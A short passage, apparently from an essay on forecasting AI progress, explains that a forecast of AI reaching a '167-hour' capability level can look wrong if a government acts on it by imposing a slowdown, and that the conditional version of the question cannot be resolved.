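Finally, a useful forecast can look wrong because people acted on it. If forecasters gave AI a 60% chance of reaching the 167-hour level and a government responded by imposing a long waiting period, AI might miss the level as a result, and the forecasters would score worse. They could instead forecast how likely AI would be to reach the level without any slowdown, but nobody could resolve that question once a government had imposed one.
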